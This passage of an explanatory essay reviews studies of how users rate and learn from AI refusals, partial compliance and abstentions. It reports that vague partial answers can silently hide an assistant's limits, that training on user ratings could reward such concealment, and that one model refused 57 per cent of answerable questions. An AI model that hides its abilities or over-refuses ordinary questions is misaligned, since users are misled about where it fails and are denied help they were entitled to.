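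People liked full answers best, even when the motive was harmful, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. Of the other responses, direct refusals lowered ratings the most. Partial compliance lowered them the least, by less than half as much as direct refusals.

Partial compliance works like a silent filter, because a person who gets a vague answer may think it is the best the assistant can do and learn something false about its abilities. The experiment could not show whether this happens, because each participant saw each kind of refusal only once, to keep them from learning to anticipate the responses. Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine language models they tested seldom used partial compliance, so users of those models would rarely have seen it.

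Nahar and colleagues studied repeated refusals to answer factual questions. They showed each of 599 people 18 answers to general questions. For one group, half the answers were right and half were wrong. For the others, two or four of the 18 were refusals, and the rest were again half right and half wrong.

Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. When there were two refusals, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Both studies therefore found that people preferred responses that hid the system's limits to ones that revealed them. Developers who train assistants on users' ratings could make it harder for people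 to learn where those assistants fail.

Refusals did not make people think the other answers were more accurate. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that users do not see refusals as evidence of a stricter standard for answering. But the researchers rotated refusals across questions regardless of whether the answer would have been wrong. The remaining answers were therefore no more accurate than those from the system that never refused, and participants were right not to think they were. The study leaves open whether people would notice if refusals did remove errors.

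Refusals are also less informative when the assistant withholds more good answers. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one Llama 3.1 model had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, but refused 57 per cent of the questions that had an answer. If the filter in the illustration withheld 57 per cent of right outputs instead of 5 per cent, only 28 per cent of its abstentions would be on small circles, down from 82 per cent, and users would learn much less from the messages about where the AI is weak.

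### Can users predict a refusal?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people can predict which requests an assistant will refuse. Studies of assistants suggest that such predictions would be difficult. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) gave eight models requests for help with scientific misconduct, then rewrote some of them as questions about whether the act was acceptable. The refusal rate rose from 52 to 88 per cent. Many users would expect the reverse, since asking whether something is wrong seems more innocent than asking for help to do it. The refusal rate was 7 percentage points lower for requests that presented the misconduct as a way to improve a document.

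The wording of refusals has also changed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that older models mostly repeated one fixed sentence. GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72 per cent of them were identical. Users can easily recognise a fixed sentence as a refusal, but they learn little from it. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A true reason could help users tell whether the model was not allowed to answer or did not know the answer.

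Developers can also send a blocked question to another model instead of refusing it. Suppose the filter in the illustration passes its 220 withheld objects to a second model that is right on 60 per cent of them. A user who knows which model answered can press "compute" on those objects and still earn 2.72 cents per object overall. A user who doesn't know and accepts every answer earns 1.84 cents, and attributes all 108 errors they see per 1,000 objects to one AI, although 88 come from the second model.
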